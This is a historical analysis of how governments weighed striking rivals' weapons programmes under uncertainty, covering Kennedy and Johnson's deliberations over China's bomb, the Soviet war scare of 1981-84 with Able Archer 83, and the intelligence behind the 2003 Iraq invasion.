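American analysts had expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came, but a decade later they overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union was deploying missiles. In June 1961 the main intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 50 to 100. By September, analysts had used photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

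The correction removed one reason for fear but made a first strike look more feasible. The same month, during the crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a plan for a small force of bombers to make a surprise attack on the few Soviet bases that could threaten the United States. President Kennedy asked questions about the plan but did not adopt it.

### Kennedy and the Chinese programme

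Kennedy was more tempted by a strike on China. William Foster, his arms control director, recalled him musing that it would not be hard to send "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed such remarks as talk, but *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to show that Kennedy's interest went well beyond talk. In January 1963 Bundy told the CIA director, John McCone, that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless Beijing gave up its programme.

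Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. They replied in April 1963 with options ranging from propaganda to a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. But General Curtis LeMay, a hawk who had built up the American bomber force, wrote in his covering note that open force was unrealistic because China might retaliate, and might not keep to a treaty it signed under attack. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the pressure led to escalation or China quickly accepted the ban.

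In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained", because those who lacked them shouted the loudest.

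In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou. He did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, which he said had rested more on hope than on realistic appraisal. Planning still continued, and in December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack.

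### The State Department's study

Until then no civilian official had examined in detail what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had spent 1963 studying what a Chinese bomb would change, and had concluded that it would change little. He reasoned that because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States, Beijing was very unlikely to use the weapon unless it was under serious attack. He expected the bomb to win China prestige and unsettle its neighbours, but thought American reassurance could deal with both effects.

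Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, estimated that an attack would put the facilities out of operation for perhaps four or five years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again, in worse conditions. Once China had a stockpile, only a general assault on its airfields and missile sites could destroy most of its weapons, and other countries would by then regard it as a legitimate nuclear power. If the United States was going to act, it should therefore act early. But Johnson judged the Chinese capability too unimportant to justify great political harm or high military risks. In terms of the strike threshold, he expected too little damage from an unchecked programme for even near-certainty about it to justify a strike.

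Johnson was also unsure what to bomb. He believed China had a plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Two other areas looked suspicious, and he doubted that even complete photographs of China would reveal every important installation. According to Burr and Richelson, Baotou had no plutonium reactor, and Lanzhou had already produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. In April, the month of Johnson's study, workers at a third site, Jiuquan, made the nuclear components of the first bomb. An attack on Baotou and Lanzhou could have wrecked the enrichment plant and still left the first bomb intact.

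A secret raid also had drawbacks. Johnson reported that a hundred men dropped from the air might overwhelm the guards at one installation and damage it before they died, but would struggle to destroy it completely. China might retaliate against Taiwan, or it might say nothing and make superficial repairs, so that American analysts could not tell from photographs whether the raid had disabled a reactor.

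### The decision of September 1964

On 15 September 1964 the president's senior advisers agreed that it would be better to let the Chinese test go ahead than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. President Lyndon Johnson approved this the same day. They left open a strike if war with China broke out for other reasons, or if Moscow would join in. McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*, described a discussion at their lunch of whether to send a spy plane over the test site. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, had in effect already decided against a strike. He said that a firm date for the test did not matter to him, because the test was inevitable and he knew of no political action he would take on learning the date. McCone replied that the government could at least warn its allies and approach the Soviets.

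Two days later, lower-ranking officials were still arguing. Robert Komer's memorandum to Bundy records that Henry Rowen of the Pentagon accused his colleagues of thinking only about the short run. Rowen argued that Soviet power had grown enormously in the fifteen years since the first Soviet test, and he saw no reason why China could not have crude intercontinental missiles in another fifteen. He also warned that India might build a bomb within a year and that the United States might have to spend $30 billion on missile defences. He believed that a limited non-nuclear air attack could destroy the two key installations and gain two to five years.

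Robert Johnson answered that one attack would only delay China's bomb programme and that repeating it would be very hard. Others worried that the precedent might make Egypt feel free to attack Israel's nuclear facilities. Several people thought Rowen had combined the best case for an American strike with the worst case for what China would do without one, and he "gladly conceded the point".

Rowen was nearly right about the missiles, since China tested an intercontinental missile over its full range in 1980. But by then Washington and Beijing had established diplomatic relations and were cooperating against Moscow. Nobody could have counted on that in 1964, but it shows what a state may gain by waiting when the danger is fifteen years away.

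It is hard to say which consideration was decisive. Burr and Richelson think Moscow's refusal effectively settled it. On 25 September Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and saw no military importance in it. But Johnson had already ruled out acting alone. He was also campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep the Vietnam conflict from becoming a war with China. Nobody knows whether Kennedy, who never saw the study of the strike, would have made the same choice.

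### How the estimates missed the Chinese test

Some American forecasts of the first Chinese test were too early and others too late. Burr and Richelson (2001) note in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* that in early 1961 Air Force analysts thought it might come late that year, while the CIA had suggested 1963. On 26 August 1964 the intelligence agencies reported that the site at Lop Nur could be ready in two months, but they did not expect a test until after the end of the year, because they assumed that the bomb would use plutonium and calculated that China did not yet have enough.

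Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, was among those who read the evidence differently. He doubted that the Chinese would put up a test tower without a bomb to put on it. An agent had also reported that China's prime minister had told Mali's leader the test would come in October. On 15 October CIA scientists revised their view and now thought a test could come at any time, probably within six to eight months. China exploded its bomb the next day, and the debris showed that the bomb had used uranium.

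The mistake could have caused a strike, but did not. If the advisers had planned to attack at the last safe moment, they would have concluded from the August estimate that they had until 1965. The analysts judged China's intentions more accurately. They had predicted that a nuclear China would remain cautious, and it did not turn on its neighbours as Kennedy had feared.

In December 1964 Rathjens reopened the case for a strike in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, arguing among other things that Johnson had given too little weight to a strike's effect on other countries that might want the bomb. In 1965 naval intelligence warned that China would soon have missiles on submarines and might fire them so that the United States would blame the Soviet Union. Nitze, by then Secretary of the Navy, and other officials proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage.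 China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s.

### What the counts show

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter identified three preemptive wars among more than sixty wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack it soon. He argued that striking first carries political costs that often outweigh the military advantage. Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, made that judgement in October 1973. Hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, she refused to strike first because she feared losing American support.

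Reiter's definition leaves out preventive wars and wars in which fear of attack was only one of several motives. His count also measures the share of wars that began with preemption, not the share of governments expecting an attack that struck first. If, hypothetically, twenty governments had expected an imminent attack and three had struck first, the risk in each such crisis would be 15%, even though preemption would account for fewer than one war in twenty. Two of his three cases involved great powers fighting each other, and one of them killed millions of people.

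Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it. Most of the attacks came during wars, such as the Second World War, when the Allies raided German facilities, and the Iran-Iraq War. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other state before, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had opposed foreign policies. These factors relate more to how threatening the rival seems than to how close it is to a bomb. All three were present in 1964, when the United States considered striking China's programme and decided against it, so they may better predict which strikes governments discuss than which they carry out.

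In peacetime, governments discussed far more strikes on nuclear programmes than they carried out. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese programmes and, in 1994, North Korea's. The Soviet Union threatened to attack China's in 1969, and India considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s. Of the six best-known peacetime cases before 2000, only Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 went ahead. Six cases are too few to show that governments usually hold back. The 95% confidence interval for the true strike rate runs from under 1% to more than 60%, and the cases are not independent, since the United States was the potential attacker in three of them.

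Secrecy also biases the count, because rejected plans may stay secret for decades while a bombed reactor is visible to everyone. Restraint is therefore probably more common than the lists show. Foster's recollection of Kennedy's musings stayed classified until 1994. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) drew attention to a diary entry about a White House meeting in June 1963. The official documentary history had omitted the entry's passage on an "accidental drop". Counting loose talk as a serious plan would bias the count the other way. Bundy wrote on one memorandum about a strike that he was for it. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* presented this as support for an attack, but Burr and Richelson are not sure whether he meant the attack or only more study of it.

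The stakes differ too much for one rate to fit every case. The United States was large, distant and far better armed than China, and could be wrong about the Chinese bomb for many years without grave danger. Israel in 1981 was a small country that feared a single bomb could destroy it. American restraint in 1964 is good evidence that a government can tolerate severe doubt about a rival's programme when it expects to deter the finished weapon, but much weaker evidence about a government that thinks the weapon would leave it without a means of deterrence.

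## The Soviet war scare of 1981 to 1984

American officials in 1964 knew little about China's bomb but were fairly sure that China would be careful with it. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s, by contrast, knew roughly what weapons the United States had, but not whether it might use them in a surprise attack. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders had come to think such an attack increasingly likely. The Board thought American analysts had missed this. But the historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders never expected an attack.

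### Why Moscow worried

Soviet leaders had lived through Germany's surprise attack of 1941. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a history written for the CIA, counts that memory among the influences on their later fears. They also had military reasons to fear a surprise attack. No Soviet bombers were ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18% of the missile submarines were on patrol or on their way there. Most of the missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but only if one of a few ageing leaders gave the order in time. The Board estimated that after an American surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war aims required, or some 1,500. Retaliation on that scale would still have made an American attack reckless.

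In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told a conference of his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first. But in July, according to an East German record that Miles cites, Andropov told the head of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that Washington was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought the United States wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate" without fighting. Andropov may have exaggerated in May to motivate his officers, or he may have been unsure.

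### Reports that nobody believed

The KGB called its search for signs of an attack RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 headquarters sent a standing order to its stations in London and other NATO capitals. Headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike, which gave officers abroad some time to notice the preparations.

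The indicators that Miles found in a 1984 East German document include blood drives, unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums moving their exhibits to safety and the mass slaughter of livestock. The Board's list adds movements of gold, fine jewellery and paintings. Most of these things also happen in peacetime. By 1986 the full list had 292 entries. If each appeared for innocent reasons in only one month out of fifty, about six would appear in an average month.

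According to the Board, none of the political reporting officers at the KGB's London station believed that an attack was near. They reported anyway, because Moscow wanted a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later recalled that stations had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it. Two of his colleagues complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

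A report is evidence of a coming attack only if officers are more likely to send it when an attack is coming than when none is. An order to report everything removes most of that difference, so headquarters learned little from the reports. But if it took them at face value, it would have grown more afraid and asked for more reports. The Board believed this happened. It is harder to establish how much of the material reached the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country, or what its members made of it.

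### A score for Soviet strength

According to the Board, the KGB also began using a computer model in 1979. The model held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, chosen from the factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 people kept it up to date, and the Politburo received its results once a month.

The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to warn the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim, from a redacted source, that a Soviet attack would follow within weeks. But the Board found no sign that the model was tied to military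 plans or that the Politburo had made its own plans based on the score.

Such a score could show that the Soviet Union was falling behind, but not that the United States wanted to attack. The KGB's analysts had assumed that a decisively superior America might be tempted to strike, so a poor harvest in Ukraine could make an American attack look more likely even if nothing had changed in Washington. The years after 1945 were an obvious test of this assumption, since the United States then had the world's only atomic bombs and did not use them against Moscow.

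The score was also dangerous because Soviet leaders could use it to judge when their chance to strike was running out. The Board called the attack that might follow a low score preemptive, but an attack set off by relative decline would be preventive.

Miles doubts that any of this was working in 1983. The East German records he uses describe RYaN as a research project whose designers were still arguing about which indicators to include. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, thought it was a waste of time. These records are hard to reconcile with the Board's description of a finished model. They cast less doubt on the Board's account of the reporting, since officers can send alarming reports long before a computer is ready to analyze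 them.

### The events of 1983

On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down incoming missiles. Andropov, who had become Soviet leader the previous November, replied in *Pravda* that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. Soviet planners feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of their forces on the ground and that the shield would stop the rest. Reagan thought the shield might take twenty years or more to build.

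On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov told the Stasi that the authorities had been convinced it was a spy plane. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the next day. Kryuchkov later called this the most dangerous episode of the decade, and Miles finds the same view in many other Russian accounts.

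On 26 September a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged it a false alarm. According to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, he kept the warning from his superiors, but Miles writes that the General Staff accepted his conclusion at once. Miles argues that commanders who expected an attack would have challenged Petrov. But the system was only a year old, and Miles also cites the incident as a sign of how little Soviet officials trusted their own technology. The commanders may therefore have feared an attack but distrusted the satellites.

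Soviet leaders were meanwhile expecting the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany that autumn. New radars and satellites had given them about 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States and a little over 15 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II would cut this to about 8 minutes, less than they had before the improvements began. They assumed the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres. The United States gave the range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases, but Soviet officers had little reason to trust an enemy's figure.

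### Able Archer

Able Archer 83 was an exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The exercise came at the end of a larger series of manoeuvres for which the United States had flown 19,000 troops to Europe under radio silence. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads. Soviet war plans often involved using exercises as cover for an attack, so Moscow had some reason to suspect NATO of doing the same.

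The usual evidence that Washington took precautions is weak. Miles writes that Reagan, the vice-president and the Joint Chiefs stayed out of the Able Archer exercise to send Moscow a clear signal, and cites a 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. But the Board, which was also gathering evidence in 1989, reported that McFarlane could not remember hearing anything about the exercise.

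Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises other findings from the Board's report. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet and allied air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet aircraft also flew more than 36 intelligence missions against the exercise, far more than in earlier years. Some intercontinental missile bases raised their readiness too, though Miles reports that their crews were told this was because of the national holiday on 7 November. The Soviet Union did not put its forces on general alert.

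General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the change in the air units and recommended that American forces not raise their readiness. He did not know that Moscow might be afraid and had received no guidance about it. The full extent of the alert became clear only two weeks after the exercise ended. The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If American forces had matched the Soviet alert, Soviet officers looking for signs of an attack would have had a real sign to report. In the spiral model, reactions like this lead frightened states into a war that neither wants.

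### What the two sides can prove

Both sides accept that RYaN existed, that Soviet leaders worried about American superiority, and that some Soviet forces went on alert in November 1983. They disagree about whether anyone with the power to order a nuclear strike thought an attack was coming.

The Board studied hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, all with American and British officials. It inferred fear from Soviet military activity, secret orders and the testimony of Gordievsky, who brought KGB documents when he defected in 1985. He said he had seen an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Miles points out that nobody has found this telegram, and that KGB officers who were then in Washington do not remember one. Mark Kramer, another historian who has worked in the Eastern archives, thinks Gordievsky misread reports of unfounded rumours.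 The Board was more cautious than some who cite it, writing that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

Miles and Kramer rely mainly on Eastern records and interviews with former Soviet officials. An East German military briefing accurately described the exercise's script and concluded that the nuclear escalation was part of the training and did not reflect NATO's view of the world. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo discussed domestic business when it met on 15 November. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member at the time, said the exercise had never been brought to the Politburo. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension in 1983 but insisted there had been no war scare.

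This is better evidence about Soviet beliefs than anything the Board had, but it has limits. The KGB's archives remain closed. Andropov was bedridden, and no record of his thoughts during those days has been found. Moscow's allies may have known less than Moscow did, and retired generals have reasons to deny that they panicked.

Miles gives weight to timing, writing that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise's script turned to nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have been most watchful. But in the Board's account, the suspension of flights lasted until the 10th. Its start is also hard to match to the exercise, which by Miles's dates ran from 7 to 11 November, because the flights stopped three days before the exercise began. Gordon Barrass, a former British intelligence analyst, dated the start of the exercise to 2 November, but a letter reprinted in Unredacted's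 *War Scare* (2017) disputes his dates using a US Air Force report written after the exercise.

The limited scale of the alert is also ambiguous. American analysts reasoned in 1984 that a government expecting an attack would have alerted more than a few air units. Some intelligence officials later told the Board that Moscow might have been preparing to defend itself while trying not to alarm NATO. A state that wanted only to show its strength might also have ordered a limited alert.

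On balance, the Eastern records make it unlikely that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike during Able Archer, but they do not rule out that some commanders took the possibility of attack seriously enough to prepare for it. Jones and his co-editors overstate the evidence when they write that the Board's report, which the government declassified with many deletions in 2015, shows the danger was real. The report shows that forces moved and that a well-informed panel inferred Soviet fear. Perroots's letter about the episode took longer to emerge. According to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, the National Security Archive, a private research group, had to sue for it in 2019.

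### How American leaders changed their minds

Most American officials at first took the Soviet alarm for propaganda. They had grounds to, since Moscow was trying to turn European voters against the new missiles and talk of war served that aim. A CIA paper of December 1983, which the National Security Archive has published, described Moscow as "playing up" the danger of war and not expecting a confrontation soon. When the British ambassador brought London's concerns to the State Department, a briefing officer there prepared a sceptical account meant, in his words, to "discourage the British". In May and August 1984 the intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In the May estimate, analysts also admitted that they knew little about how the Politburo made decisions.

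On 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. The Able Archer exercise probably did not prompt this entry, since his daily intelligence briefings never mentioned it. In June 1984 the CIA director, William Casey, sent him a list of unusual Soviet activities that included converting tractor factories to make tanks and no longer lending army trucks for the harvest. Casey argued that steps this expensive were unlikely to be bluster, and Reagan found the list "really scary".

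Casey's argument follows the same logic as Fearon's point that a signal is convincing only if sending it requires some sacrifice. But the sacrifice could show only that Moscow was serious. A state preparing to attack would also build tanks, and Casey himself presented the activities as signs of growing Soviet aggressiveness. McFarlane knew that the idea of an American strike was preposterous, so he doubted that the Soviets could really fear one, but they did not share his knowledge of American intentions. Reagan still wasn't sure, and asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only pretending to.

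Gordievsky's debriefing reached American agencies in October 1985. By 1988 their analysts accepted that RYaN came from real concern among Soviet leaders, but they put this conclusion in a tightly restricted annex that policymakers were unlikely to read. Perroots complained to the Board when he retired in 1989, and the Board's inquiry followed.

The Board mainly criticized analysts for picking one explanation and defending it. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was and ask what would happen if the government wrongly dismissed it. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the Soviet fear was real, that ignoring real fear would do 100 units of harm, and that treating a bluff as fear would do 5. The expected harm would then be 10 units from ignoring the signs and 4.5 from taking them seriously. This comparison depends heavily on what taking them seriously involves.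 Warning the commanders of an exercise that the other side might be frightened does almost no harm. Cancelling the Pershing deployment would have harmed NATO a great deal, and if the alarm was propaganda, it would have given Moscow what it wanted.

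## Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2007

President George W. Bush twice had to decide whether to attack a Middle Eastern state over a suspected weapons programme. In March 2003 he invaded Iraq to remove weapons that it no longer had. In 2007 he declined to bomb a building in Syria that his intelligence agencies had correctly identified as a nuclear reactor, and Israel bombed it instead.

### A doctrine for uncertain threats

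In September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that made acting first a general policy. The administration reasoned that the greater a threat is, the riskier it is to do nothing, so it saw a compelling case for action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack" (reprinted in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*).

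Lawyers had usually taken an imminent threat to mean forces visibly preparing to attack. The Bush administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and what it called rogue states, which might strike without warning using easily hidden weapons. The hijackers of 2001 had made no preparations that satellites could detect. But the change removed the feature that separates preemption from prevention, because a weapons programme years from completion could now count as an imminent threat.

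Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* points out that the policy also covered rogue states with no demonstrable link to terrorists of global reach. The administration did not specify how much evidence would justify an attack or how much would rule one out. A threat works best when its target knows how to avoid an attack, but a government accused of hiding weapons could not tell from this doctrine what proof of their absence would be enough.

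### The estimate of October 2002

The most thorough American assessment of Iraq's weapons came late in the debate over war. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate inquiry, senators requested it in September 2002, when Congress was already discussing military action. The American intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives their joint judgement, devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They finished this one within weeks.

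In the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They thought Iraq could build a bomb within several months to a year if it bought enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium abroad.

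The analysts admitted that they lacked specific information on many important points, including Iraq's chemical stockpile, which they put at 100 to 500 tonnes. They blamed the gaps on Iraqi deception, with some reason. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had uncovered a nuclear programme far larger than American intelligence had known about. Having underestimated Iraq once, the analysts assumed that they were again seeing only part of what was there, and on that assumption a lack of evidence hardly counts against the existence of a programme.

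The sharpest disagreement concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Technical experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were much more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq was ordering very large quantities and doing unusually little to hide the purchases. The Department of Energy still agreed with the majority that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's bureau found the evidence for a coherent programme inadequate, and it declined to predict when Iraq would complete "activities it does not now see happening". It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Air Force's intelligence director also dissented,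 doubting that Iraq's new drones were mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents.

On 4 October the CIA published an unclassified version of the estimate, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified estimate had begun "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes. The public paper dropped "We judge that", which presented a judgement as a fact. Even so, the classified version was written with similar confidence, and the Senate inquiry found the key judgements in the two versions almost identical. Vice President Dick Cheney had gone further in August, telling veterans that there was "no doubt" Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had weapons of mass destruction.

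### The fear of a handover to al-Qaeda

The agencies had only low confidence in their judgements about when Saddam would use his weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share them with al-Qaeda. The case for war depended heavily on these questions of intent, because a stockpile he dared not use would have posed little danger to Americans.

The estimate gave some reasons to think deterrence was working. Iraq appeared to be holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States because it feared exposure would strengthen the case for war. The analysts thought it would probably attempt such attacks if it believed an assault on the regime was imminent or unavoidable. Saddam might then turn to al-Qaeda for a last act of revenge. On this analysis, an invasion was the event most likely to cause the handover of weapons it was meant to prevent.

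The administration worried that Saddam might give a weapon to terrorists, hoping to escape blame and avoid the retaliation that an attack with his own missiles would invite. This fear was reasonable in principle, but the administration needed some evidence that Saddam would trust a group he did not control with weapons that could bring about his own destruction.

*What Caused the Iraq War* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) argues that the war was rational, but calls the intelligence behind the fear that Iraq would give nuclear weapons to terrorists "flimsy". Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a captured al-Qaeda trainer, claimed that Iraq had taught al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on this claim in his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, and al-Libi withdrew it in 2004. That year the 9/11 Commission reported that Iraq and al-Qaeda had been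 in contact, but that it had seen no evidence of a "collaborative operational relationship".

### What the inspectors found

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. His experts thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for centrifuges, and had found that documents describing a uranium sale from Niger were forged.

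Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, was more guarded. In January he had complained that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By March Iraq was cooperating more and had destroyed dozens of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Blix had found no hidden stockpiles, though he could not yet account for everything Iraq had once possessed. He said the remaining work would take months, but the invasion began within two weeks.

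These findings should have changed an official's mind less if Iraq was good at hiding a nuclear programme. Suppose an official thought it 80% likely that Iraq had an active one. If the official believed inspectors would miss a real programme one time in five, their failure to find one should have lowered that estimate to 44%. If the official believed they would miss it nine times in ten, the estimate should have fallen only to 78%.

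Inspections in Iraq were most informative about nuclear weapons, the kind that most worried Washington, because a nuclear programme was the hardest to hide. American agencies estimated that Iraq would need about 25,000 centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for two bombs a year. By contrast, they believed that Iraq made biological agents in mobile facilities that could evade detection. That claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up.

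Waiting longer would also have carried little risk by the agencies' own estimates. They did not expect Iraq to have a nuclear weapon before 2007, or 2005 in a much less likely case, unless it obtained bomb material abroad. Supporters of the war could answer that Iraq had readmitted the inspectors only because an army was gathering on its border, and that the army could not stay there indefinitely. Saddam might then rebuild his programmes once the troops had left, a commitment problem that inspecting existing buildings could not solve.

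The Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons after the invasion. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by the mid-1990s. The group also concluded that Saddam hoped to recover the ability to make such weapons after international sanctions ended, though it found no formal written plan for doing so. The inspectors had been right about what Iraq possessed, but the administration had some grounds for distrusting Iraq's intentions.

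### Why Saddam did not remove the doubt

In December 2002 Iraq declared that it had no prohibited weapons. The declaration was true but could not persuade Washington, since an Iraq hiding weapons would have said the same. Iraq needed convincing records and witnesses to show what it had destroyed, and those it offered were not enough.

One explanation is that Saddam had two audiences, the United States and Iran. He had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and still feared it. If he proved to the United States that he was disarmed, Iran would learn this too. The political scientist David Lake argues that Saddam deliberately obscured the facts to deter Iran and his own potentially rebellious Shia majority. The survey group's report also emphasised Iran, and Debs and Monteiro cite its conclusion that Saddam saw advantages in leaving Iran, Israel and Iraqis unsure.

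The interviews with Saddam support part of this account. In June 2004 he told George Piro, the American agent who questioned him in captivity, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. This helps explain why he excluded them before November 2002. It explains less about the months that followed, when he let them in and invasion was a more pressing danger than Iran. After his defeat, Saddam also had reason to present his conduct as strategy. The survey group learned that he had surprised some of his generals late in 2002 by telling them that Iraq had no such weapons. Spies or intercepted conversations could therefore have given Washington false information from Iraqis who believed it.

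Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has worked with Iraqi records, argued in 2020 that Iraq did less deliberate bluffing than this. Iraqi officials had cheated in the early 1990s and feared that admitting it fully would bring more punishment. They were drawing on experience from 1995, when Iraq disclosed much more about its past biological weapons programme after Saddam's son-in-law defected, and inspectors became more suspicious of everything else it had told them. A government in this position may hide old records long after it has destroyed the weapons, and outsiders may not be able to tell this from hiding weapons.

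There is fairly good evidence that fear of Iran made Saddam reluctant to expose his weakness, but much weaker evidence that he was still deliberately bluffing in March 2003.

### Was the war a rational mistake?

Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States could have reasoned correctly and still invaded a country with no weapons of mass destruction. They think it mainly wanted to prevent an Iraqi nuclear bomb, which would have protected Saddam from any outside attempt to remove him. After its easy victory in 1991, the United States expected a war to be a small burden compared with deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq. It could not prove that Iraq had no nuclear programme, or be sure of detecting a future one in time.

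They attribute the timing to the attacks of September 2001, which shook the administration's trust in its intelligence agencies and made it more afraid of unlikely disasters. They argue that the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, whose programme was real, because North Korea could already inflict terrible damage on South Korea with conventional weapons. That threat limited what Washington could do to North Korea, so a North Korean bomb would have changed less.

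They also connect the Iraq War with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney, under which the government should treat unlikely but catastrophic threats as if they were certain, rather than weigh the risks carefully. In the threshold model described earlier, severe enough damage can justify a strike even when its probability is small, but the government must still weight the damage by that probability. A government that treats a 1% chance as a certainty will accept a hundred times the losses from war that the danger warrants.

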